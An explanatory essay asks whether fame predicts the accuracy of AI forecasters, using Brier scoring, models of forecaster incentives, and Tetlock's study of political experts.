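# Does public prominence predict the accuracy of AI researchers' forecasts?

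## What the question means and how forecasts are scored

In August 2025 a social-media user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Elon Musk, who headed Tesla and the AI company xAI, replied, "Your estimates are about right." *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares this forecast with one from a panel of AI experts, whose median member expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030.

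AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect jobs, firms and governments. Most people hear such forecasts from a few famous people. The question of whether fame predicts accuracy is older than the current AI boom. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts and waiting for the outcomes (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Much of the vocabulary for judging AI forecasters comes from that work.

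### What "prominent" means

Murphy and colleagues use "prominent" for both sides of the contrast above. They recruited "prominent experts" whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, and compared them with "prominent leaders of frontier AI labs". Many of the experts counted as prominent because of their citations and conference papers, while the leaders did because of the companies they run and the news coverage they receive.

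"Prominence" can mean at least four things. The first is media attention, or how often newspapers and broadcasters mention someone. The second is scientific standing, or what other researchers think of a person's work, which is usually measured by citations and prizes. The third is executive office, which brings attention because reporters quote the head of a large AI company whatever that person's training. The fourth is popularity as a commentator, which means having a large audience for what one writes or says about AI, with or without a laboratory or company. The sense that matters to a newspaper reader is public attention from any of these sources. Scientific standing can produce such attention but often does not, and many highly cited computer scientists are unknown outside their field.

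Several of the best-known AI forecasters are researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun made their names working on neural networks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, trained in computer science and cognitive neuroscience. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry after his company's AlphaFold system learned to predict protein structures. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Manyika, 2026) sketches his career. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, co-wrote a much-cited 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are entrepreneurs whose reputations do not rest on research. Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase is not an AI researcher either, though newspapers quote him on AI and jobs. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, but the public knows him mainly as a critic of AI companies.

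These overlaps make it hard to isolate the effect of fame. A gap in accuracy between company leaders and an expert panel could come from fame, but it could also come from the leaders' access to unreleased models or their interest in selling products. The panel is also not limited to little-known experts, because Murphy and colleagues invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

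### What makes a statement scorable

To score a forecast, a grader needs a date on which to check the result, a measurable outcome and a probability. The outcome must be one that people who disagree about AI would measure the same way, such as an official unemployment rate or a score on a named test. Without a probability, the grader can't distinguish a confident forecast from a guess. A question whose outcome is now known is a *resolved question*, and only forecasts on resolved questions can be scored.

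Murphy and colleagues quote statements by company leaders, and five of these show that a statement can meet some of the requirements but not others. Two of the five mention AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which loosely means an AI system that matches people at most mental work.

| Speaker and claim | Date | Measurable outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024: AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined | By 2030 | None | "~100%" |
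| Altman, January 2025: someone develops AGI | During Donald Trump's second term | None | "probably" |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None | "will" |
| Amodei, May 2025: overall unemployment reaches 10–20% | Within one to five years | Unemployment rate | "could" |
| Hassabis, August 2025: something one could reasonably call AGI | In five to ten years | None | "maybe" |

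Musk's statement is unusual in including a number, but there is no agreed way to measure the combined intelligence of all humans. Statistics offices can measure the outcome of Amodei's unemployment forecast, but because he said "could", no unemployment rate in 2030 would contradict it.

A number and a date are still not enough to score a claim if it doesn't specify what the number describes. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated claims by named people, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. One member of the expert panel took him to mean all coding in the United States. Others might take him to mean code at Anthropic, or at companies that had already adopted the tools, and each reading leads to a different grade.

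Definitions of AGI cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI's arrival to differing definitions. But they add that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree widely.

Forecast questions can be worded more precisely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human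 labor. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. This rule is clear, but it makes the forecast partly a guess about what colleagues will believe. Careful wording also does not always work. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many respondents misread it. People answering questions in live interviews won't define their terms this carefully, which is probably the main reason most public statements about AI cannot be scored.

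### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the *Brier score*. The score for one event is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across events, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

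Take two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, and five invented events.

| Event | Happened? | Ruth says | Ruth's score | Omar says | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model passes a set mark on a math test | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| AI company's revenue doubles in a year | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| New model comes out before July | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
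| Unemployment passes 8% | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Driverless taxis open in a given city | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 80% | 0.64 |
| **Average** | | | **0.1825** | | **0.16** |

Ruth and Omar favored the same outcome for every event, and both were right on four out of five, so a count of correct forecasts would rank them equal. Omar has the better Brier score because Ruth's near-certainty about the taxis worsened her score more than her confidence on the other four events improved it. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio show, that being right or wrong in this kind of scoring "is a matter of degree".

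Ruth's problem is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. She was 95% sure of her side each time but right only 80% of the time, while Omar was 80% sure and right 80% of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still score poorly. Suppose a third forecaster says 60% for all five events. Three of the five happened, so the calibration is perfect, but the average score is a poor 0.24 because this forecaster never separated the events that would happen from those that would not. That second skill is usually called *resolution* (unrelated to a question resolving), and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the score's two components.

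Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score to expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term comes from uncertainty about the event and can't be avoided. The other is a penalty for announcing a probability one does not believe, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 80% and announces 95% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to their expected penalty, which is the difference between Ruth's and Omar's scores. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Murphy and colleagues tie part of their panelists' pay to proper scoring rules, but a person talking to a journalist faces no such penalty.

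Five events are far too few to rank forecasters. If the taxi service had opened, Ruth would have averaged 0.0025 and Omar 0.04, and she would look like the better forecaster. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting as a field. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Harford contrasts an easy question, whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A forecaster who answers only easy questions will have an excellent Brier score, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions at about the same time.

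### Dates without probabilities

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, often human-level performance at most tasks. Public timelines usually give only a year, so a grader has to add an assumption to score them.

A grader can treat "by 2029" as a 100% probability that the event will happen by then. The score is then 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, which is harsh on a forecaster who meant "more likely than not". Reading the year as a median, with even odds of the event coming before or after it, is less harsh, but a single forecast then scores 0.25 whatever happens. The median reading can be tested on a large collection of forecasts, because about half of the events should have happened by their stated dates. A grader can also count years of error, so that a forecast of 2027 for an event that happens in 2030 is three years too early. This distinguishes near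 misses from large errors, but if the stated date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the grader can calculate only a minimum error.

A forecast given as a single year may not be a median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the dates in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, were its authors' modal forecast, meaning the single most likely course of events. When the possible dates stretch far into the future, the most likely year can come well before the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. In that case, if the event hasn't happened by the most likely year, that is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

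A single date mainly leaves out the spread of the forecaster's beliefs, which is needed to check calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for probabilities. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. In a headline, this would become "experts expect AGI in 2050". Multiplying the two answers, which is only approximate for medians, gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A grader could score the 20% forecast in 2039 without waiting for the later dates.

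### Capability and diffusion

In 2016 Hinton said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and that hospitals should stop training new ones. He gave a date but didn't say how to test the forecast. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts it as met if AI had displaced human radiologists by about 2021, with demand or headcount falling. This tests how many people hospitals employ, although Hinton's sentence about deep learning was about how well a system reads scans.

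A *capability forecast* is about what AI systems can do. A *diffusion forecast* is about how widely people use them and how that use affects jobs, firms and growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that any forecast of AI's economic effects is unavoidably a joint forecast of capabilities and diffusion. To separate the two, they described slow, moderate and rapid progress in capabilities by 2030, then asked respondents how likely each scenario was and what the economy would look like in it. They also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of systems that already work.

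Public statements seldom separate forecasts of what machines will be able to do from forecasts of how widely they will be adopted. Musk's endorsement of "all jobs by 2030" requires very capable machines, and also employers, regulators and customers who accept them everywhere within about five years. If the jobs still exist in 2030, the forecast will have failed, but that alone will not show that he misjudged the machines. A forecaster can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the other, so a track record that pools them may not be an accurate measure of either skill.

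### Panels, superforecasters and the three questions about fame

The "median expert" in the opening contrast is an *aggregate forecast*, a single number made from many people's answers, in this case the middle answer when they are ranked. The middle half of the panel's forecasts ranged from a 4% fall in white-collar jobs to a 5% rise. Contributors to the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, predict total American employment, and the site updates its aggregate with each new prediction. In 2026 the hub's median forecast was a 0.5% fall by 2030.

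Some panels also include *superforecasters*, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most of the superforecasters Murphy and colleagues recruited had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. That tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics, such as elections and treaties, so accuracy on them may not carry over to AI.

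Because both individual and aggregate forecasts can be compared, "does prominence predict accuracy?" can mean three different things, which people often confuse. The simplest question is whether famous forecasters are less accurate than others on the same events. A newspaper reader needs that answer when the forecaster's name is the only information available.

A separate question is whether fame still predicts accuracy once thinking style and knowledge are known. Suppose television producers prefer hedgehogs, Tetlock's name for experts who reason from one big idea, to foxes, who combine many partial ones, and that hedgehogs forecast badly. Famous experts would then do worse on average, but a famous hedgehog would do no worse than an obscure one, so an editor who knows how an expert reasons would learn nothing more about their accuracy from their fame.

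Finally, a government office that already has a panel's median forecast needs to know whether a famous person's forecast adds information. Suppose the panel expects AI to score 40 on some test, a company leader expects 90, and the result is 60. The leader was off by 30 points and the panel by 20, but the average of their forecasts, 65, was off by only 5. If the panel tends to err low and the leader tends to err high, the leader's forecast is still worth some weight even though it is less accurate. A famous person who repeats the panel's forecast of 40 is as accurate as the panel but adds no information.

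## Why fame and accuracy might come apart or go together

The answers to all three questions depend partly on how forecasters become famous. Those who became famous by being right many times should keep forecasting well, while those who became famous by sounding certain probably won't.

### Selection for confidence and early dates

In an interview with WNYC Studios, Tetlock said that hedgehogs provide better sound bites because they make unequivocal predictions, while foxes qualify theirs with words like "however" and "although". Programs also tend to set an entertaining liberal hedgehog against an entertaining conservative one. Tetlock had found that hedgehogs were less accurate on average, so favoring them lowers the accuracy of the experts on air.

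Wrong forecasts do little to reduce a forecaster's prominence. Tetlock described how a hedgehog's supporters help explain away failures by saying that the event will still happen soon or that the forecast was "the right mistake to have made". People remember Winston Churchill's early warnings about Nazi Germany better than his predictions about India, which were badly wrong.

Audiences may like confidence as much as producers do. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* describes experiments in which people tried to sell advice to customers. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete with other sellers.

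What people predict also affects whether anyone hears about it. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives several reasons of this kind. For example, someone writing a book about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it by 2040, but may leave it out if she expects it in 2070. Using data from before the current AI boom, AI Impacts estimated that public statements gave median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys did. That suggests public statements are not a fair sample of opinion, but it doesn't show which group was right. If human-level AI arrives sooner than most researchers expected, selection for early dates will have favored the better forecasts.

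### The reward for being right alone

Even a forecaster who knows the true odds may do better by announcing something else. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who have the same information, agree on the probabilities and know what the others are forecasting, so any disagreement in their published forecasts comes from incentives.

Each economist predicts a number, such as next year's growth rate rounded to a tenth of a percent. The employer pays less for larger squared errors and adds a bonus if the forecast is exactly right, because a correct forecast brings the firm publicity. Economists who make the same correct forecast share that publicity. The expected wage from predicting *x* is

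*w*\* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* · *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*).

Here *w*\* is base pay, *μ* is the expected growth rate, *f*(*x*) is the probability that growth is *x*, *n*(*x*) is the number of economists predicting *x*, and *P* is the value of the publicity. The employer sets how much accuracy and publicity matter by choosing *s* and *b*.

If only accuracy matters (*b* = 0), everyone predicts *μ*. If only publicity matters (*s* = 0), economists spread out until *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) is the same for every forecast. Suppose growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If 100 economists all predicted 2%, each could expect 0.5% of the prize. One who switched to 3% would have a 25% chance of winning all of it. Others would switch to 1% or 3% until 50 economists predicted 2% and 25 predicted each of the other values. Half of the economists would then be predicting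 a growth rate other than the one they thought most likely.

When employers reward both accuracy and publicity, the economists whose pay depends most on publicity make the forecasts furthest from the consensus. These forecasts can be too high or too low, and the deviations cancel out in the average forecast if the possible outcomes are distributed symmetrically.

To test this, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US growth by 129 firms from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed by an average of 0.82 points and made the largest errors. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

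This fits the model, but the evidence is indirect. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Economists with unusual opinions may also be more likely to leave a bank and start their own firm, in which case their boldness came before the incentive. Laster and colleagues also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists keep calling people with extreme opinions whether or not they turn out to be right. If so, a permanent optimist or pessimist could stay famous without ever making a correct forecast.

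### Reputation and contests

Wanting to look well informed can also make a forecaster more cautious. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want a reputation for good information with those who compete in a winner-take-all contest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two theories in one model.

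These forecasters have private information, unlike the economists in the publicity model. Everyone starts with the same public expectation *μ*, which has precision *ν* (one divided by the variance). Each forecaster then sees a private signal *s*, which is the true outcome plus a random error with precision *τ*. The honest forecast is the weighted average (*νμ* + *τs*)/(*ν* + *τ*). If the public expects growth of 2%, the forecaster's signal is 4% and the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%.

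Now suppose the forecaster cares about reputation, and clients assume that forecasts are honest. Clients who hear 3% can work out that the signal was 4%, and they will later judge the forecaster's information by how close that signal was to actual growth. Since the forecaster expects growth of 3%, the forecaster would like clients to believe that the signal was also 3%, and can achieve this by forecasting 2.5%. The forecaster is therefore tempted to stay close to the consensus.

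Clients who understand the temptation will stop taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster can then credibly tell them whether the signal was above or below expectations, but not by how much, so the forecast is vague. A famous researcher who says only that AI will arrive sooner than most people think is making this kind of forecast.

In the contest, the closest forecast wins and joint winners share the prize. The chance of winning is greatest at the honest forecast of 3%. Forecasting slightly above 3% hardly reduces that chance, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with because it is further from the public expectation of 2%. The forecaster therefore exaggerates in the direction of the private signal. With these numbers, the formula in Marinovic and colleagues gives a forecast of about 3.24%. The same evidence could lead the same person to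 say 2.5%, 3% or 3.24%, depending on the reward and on what the audience believes.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the model on 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. This suggests that they were competing for attention more than protecting their reputations, but forecasters who sincerely overrate their own information would produce the same result.

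Some evidence suggests that forecasters are sincerely overconfident. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in an anonymous survey, where forecasters have no publicity to gain, than in a survey that named them, though forecasters may submit the same numbers to both. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that professional forecasters typically over-react to their own news, and explained this with a psychological model of how people form beliefs. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* extends this finding to people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. Publicity therefore probably doesn't fully explain bold forecasts, so private scoring can remove a reason to exaggerate without correcting sincere mistakes.

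Forecasters' skill relative to their rivals may also affect how extreme their forecasts are. In the model in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), the best forecaster can gain by moving toward the prior expectation, while less skilled ones have more reason to go to extremes. Losing may also do forecasters little harm. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that people who enter many competitions can choose which results to publicize. Commentators on AI can do this even more easily, since most of their predictions are never ranked.

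### Something to sell

Commercial interest usually pushes forecasts in one direction, whereas the desire for publicity can push them in either. Laster and colleagues cite an earlier finding by the economist Takatoshi Ito that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. They found little sign of this in their own growth data, but they acknowledge that their test was weak because their industries did not divide clearly into those that gain from strong growth and those that don't.

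In AI the interests are clearer. A company leader who is raising money benefits if investors believe that very capable systems are close. A nonprofit that works on AI risks may raise funds more easily if donors think the danger is near, and a commentator whose audience comes for skepticism has a reason to remain skeptical. Marinovic and colleagues also extended their model to forecasters who gain from appearing optimistic. In that version, the bias grows as the forecaster's information becomes more precise.

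Forecasters can be biased without being dishonest. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. The median researcher working on artificial general intelligence gave dates about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that area, although greater expertise could also explain the gap. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes a simpler explanation for biased forecasts, that errors in one direction hurt the forecaster more. Someone who thinks a missed warning about AI is much worse than a false alarm may sensibly name an early date, but a grader will still count it as an error if the event hasn't happened by then.

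### Lucky calls

Luck can make someone famous even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The weaker ones varied more, and by luck a few of them erred mostly in the direction of what happened. Suppose each of 100 events has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 50% will have squared errors that add up to exactly 25. One who says 40% or 60% at random should expect a worse total of 26, but still has about a 15% chance of beating the first. In a large field, some of the weaker forecasters will probably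 finish ahead of the best ones.

This extreme result requires some forecasters to be almost perfect, which is hard to believe in AI forecasting. When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones won more often, but the winners still weren't concentrated among the very best. The simulation also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters often rely on the same mistaken evidence.

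The Blue Chip records are consistent with luck playing a large role. Four of the 38 firms beat the consensus in 1977–86 and ten did so in 1987–95, but no firm did both. If success in each period were random, we would expect about one firm to succeed in both, and the chance of none doing so would be more than one in four. The result doesn't rule out skill, but it suggests that a forecaster who becomes famous for one success will tend to look ordinary afterward. If the success came from a habit of making extreme forecasts, later results may be worse than ordinary, as Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found among economic forecasters.

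### Skill, inside information and control

Accurate forecasting can also bring deserved attention. When Laurence Meyer was a nominee for the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the top Blue Chip forecast. A good record over many questions is better evidence of skill than a single win. In Aldous's simulation, a forecaster whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than a rival's had about a 75% chance of scoring better over 100 questions. Few public figures in AI have made close to 100 forecasts that can be scored.

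Company leaders also have the advantage of access to unreleased models. Research on company earnings gives some idea of how much inside access can help. Trueman notes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts* that studies commonly find managers' forecasts at least as accurate as those analysts release later, even though the analysts could have read the managers' forecasts first.

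Insiders' advantage in forecasting depends on the question. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that managers were more accurate than analysts when earnings depended on the managers' own actions, and less accurate when earnings moved with economy-wide factors such as GDP and energy costs. But *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) found that managers' relative accuracy improved in downturns, apparently because they could better judge how the downturn would affect their own firms. By analogy, the head of an AI company should have an advantage in forecasting what the company's next model can do, but a much smaller one in forecasting national unemployment.

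A forecaster with good private information should also be bolder. In the growth example above, if the private signal were nine times as precise as the public expectation, the honest forecast would be 3.8% instead of 3%. An outsider therefore can't tell from a leader's extreme forecast alone whether the leader has good private information or is exaggerating.

Leaders can also help make their predictions come true. Amodei could bring AI's share of code at Anthropic closer to 90% by telling his engineers to use it, but he doesn't control all coding in the United States. A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If Amodei's warning about unemployment led governments to prevent job losses, graders would count the forecast as a miss.

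### Boldness in slow and fast fields

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every event in some field a 30% chance, and a bold forecaster gives every event 90%. Their expected Brier scores depend on how often such events happen. The last column of the table shows the expected score for the average of the two forecasts.

| How often events happen | Cautious: 30% | Bold: 90% | Average: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
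| 30% of the time | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 80% of the time | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

For example, when events happen 30% of the time, the bold forecaster's expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.57. The bold forecaster does better whenever events happen more than 60% of the time.

Forecasters who habitually predict dramatic change can score well in one field and poorly in another, even if they can't tell which events are more likely than others. In politics, dramatic changes are often less common than commentators expect, so this habit usually leads to poor scores. If AI systems keep passing tests earlier than most people expect, the same habit will lead to good scores on AI capabilities. A finding that bold political experts are inaccurate therefore may not apply to AI. Scores could also differ between topics within AI, because capabilities could advance quickly while employment changes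 slowly.

Someone who doesn't know whether a field is slow or fast can do well by averaging the cautious and bold forecasts. If the two cases in the table are equally likely, the expected scores are 0.31 for the cautious forecaster, 0.37 for the bold one and 0.25 for the average of their forecasts.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

With enough dated forecasts, researchers could check for each mechanism.

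| Mechanism | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Media prefer confident speakers | Confident wording leads to more coverage among equally accurate people. Fame predicts accuracy less well once thinking style is known. |
| Being right alone pays | People who depend on publicity are further from the consensus, on both sides. They become less extreme when only private scores count. |
| Forecasters protect a reputation | People with more to lose give vaguer forecasts or stay closer to the consensus. |
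| Forecasters have something to sell | Errors favor the employer, and their direction changes when the person changes jobs. |
| A lucky call brings fame | The person was no more accurate than others before the call, apart from the call itself, and is no more accurate afterward. |
| Skill brings fame | The person was more accurate than others before becoming famous, and remains so. |
| Leaders have inside information | Leaders do best on their own companies' models over short periods, and their advantage shrinks once outsiders can use those models. |
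| Leaders control the outcome | Leaders are more accurate about their own companies' decisions than about the same decisions at rival companies. |

Some of these checks require forecasts from before a person became famous, which are hard to find because few people recorded them. Checks of boldness also need some questions on which AI progress was slower than expected. If every question in the sample is about a test that AI systems passed earlier than expected, forecasters who always predict rapid progress will look skilled whether or not they are.

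## Fame and thinking style among political experts

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), first published in 2005, compares political experts' accuracy with how well known they were and how they reasoned. Its main finding is about thinking style. Its evidence on fame is too weak to prove that famous experts forecast badly, though journalists often cite it as proof.

### Who took part and what they predicted

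Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. According to Cato Unbound, an online magazine, they included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and all were anonymous volunteers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, dates the study to 1987–2003.

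The experts in Tetlock's study were anonymous, so a well-known commentator could not gain publicity by giving him an extreme answer. The same person may have been less careful on television. If so, famous experts were less accurate in public than they were in the study.

Most questions had three possible outcomes. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One typical question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another was whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

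Each expert answered questions about four countries, two of them outside the expert's own field. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that "short-term" forecasts in Tetlock's book looked one or two years ahead and "long-term" ones usually three to five. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote the book. His results on long-range forecasting therefore cover much shorter periods than most AI timelines.

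Cato Unbound reports about 28,000 predictions, while the Journal of Accountancy reports 82,361. The larger total probably counts each probability separately. Three probabilities for each of 28,000 forecasts would make 84,000, and the total would be slightly lower because some questions had only two outcomes, such as whether a president would still be in office on a certain date.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on *discrimination*, which other researchers call resolution. The calibration score is based on the squared gaps between the probabilities experts gave and how often the events happened, so a score of 0.01 means a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are not very good at forecasting but often act as if they are.

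### Experts, guessing and simple rules

For comparison, Tetlock calculated how well a "dart-throwing chimp" that gave every outcome the same probability would have done. He also tested several statistical rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blogger's summary of the book, lists the results as combined accuracy scores, where higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
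| Extrapolating each case's own trend, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating each case's own trend, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Frequencies for the whole period, including the future | 0.00 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, expansive version | −0.045 |

The average expert did slightly better than chance and worse than someone who assumed that each country's recent trend would continue. The best human forecasters explained at most about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. However, experts beat both simple rules that used only how often each outcome had happened in the recent past.

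Many writers have made the experts' results sound worse than they were. Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*, wrote that the experts chose the right answer less than 33% of the time. RealClearWire's *Trust the Experts* (2025) says they did slightly worse than a coin toss. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers exaggerated the experts' failures, and deny that Tetlock's book showed the experts to be no better than chimps. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said he considered British politician Michael Gove's dismissal of expert opinion on Brexit a "somewhat dangerous misreading" of the book.

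A forecaster can choose the right outcome more often than a chimp and still score worse. Suppose an expert favors one of three outcomes on each question and is right half the time, while the chimp gives each outcome an equal chance. The score is the sum of the squared errors for all three outcomes, so lower is better, and the chimp scores 0.67 on every question. If the expert gives the favored outcome 90% and the others 5% each, the score is 0.015 when right and 1.715 when wrong, for an average of 0.865. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same choices would average 0.625 and beat the chimp, so the expert scores worse only because of overconfidence.

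Specialist knowledge did little to improve forecasting accuracy. According to CXO Advisory, a research firm that reviewed Tetlock's book, experts did better than undergraduates but about the same as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their own fields. Both groups overestimated the chance of change, experts more than dilettantes. The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock's view that leading scholars are no better at judging emerging situations than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

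The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had chosen questions on which experts were bound to do badly. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), he cites a rule in the book's appendix that questions must pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan takes this to mean that Tetlock left out whatever experts considered obvious, including most of what they agree on. If so, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but can't show that they are wrong about their field's core findings.

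Caplan is probably right that the choice of questions helped the chimp. The fixed answers probably helped too, since a chimp choosing among three ranges for GDP growth will be right a third of the time, while one naming a growth rate from scratch would usually be far off. However, the extrapolation rules were more accurate than the experts on the same questions, and the difficulty of the questions can't explain why some experts were more accurate than others. Caplan's defense of expert consensus also doesn't cover most public arguments about AI, such as when AGI will arrive, because experts disagree on those questions.

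Later results suggest that the value of expertise depends on the topic. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting national border changes. This evidence is weak because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons also depended partly on chance. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

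### How much fame mattered

The *Journal of Accountancy* says that experts whom the media seek out do even worse than their colleagues, because the most famous make the most overblown forecasts. Others call fame the best predictor of error. But according to Overcoming Bias, better-known experts were only slightly less accurate, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

Fame was the strongest predictor of accuracy among the background factors, but none of them was significant, including education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information. The stronger claim about fame may have arisen because it ranked first among these weak predictors.

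Overcoming Bias gives neither the size of the correlation nor Tetlock's measure of fame, but the sample size suggests an upper limit on the correlation. If Tetlock tested a single correlation across all 284 experts at the usual 5% level, any correlation stronger than about 0.12 would have been significant. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation in accuracy, so knowing which of two experts was more famous would have been very little help in choosing between them.

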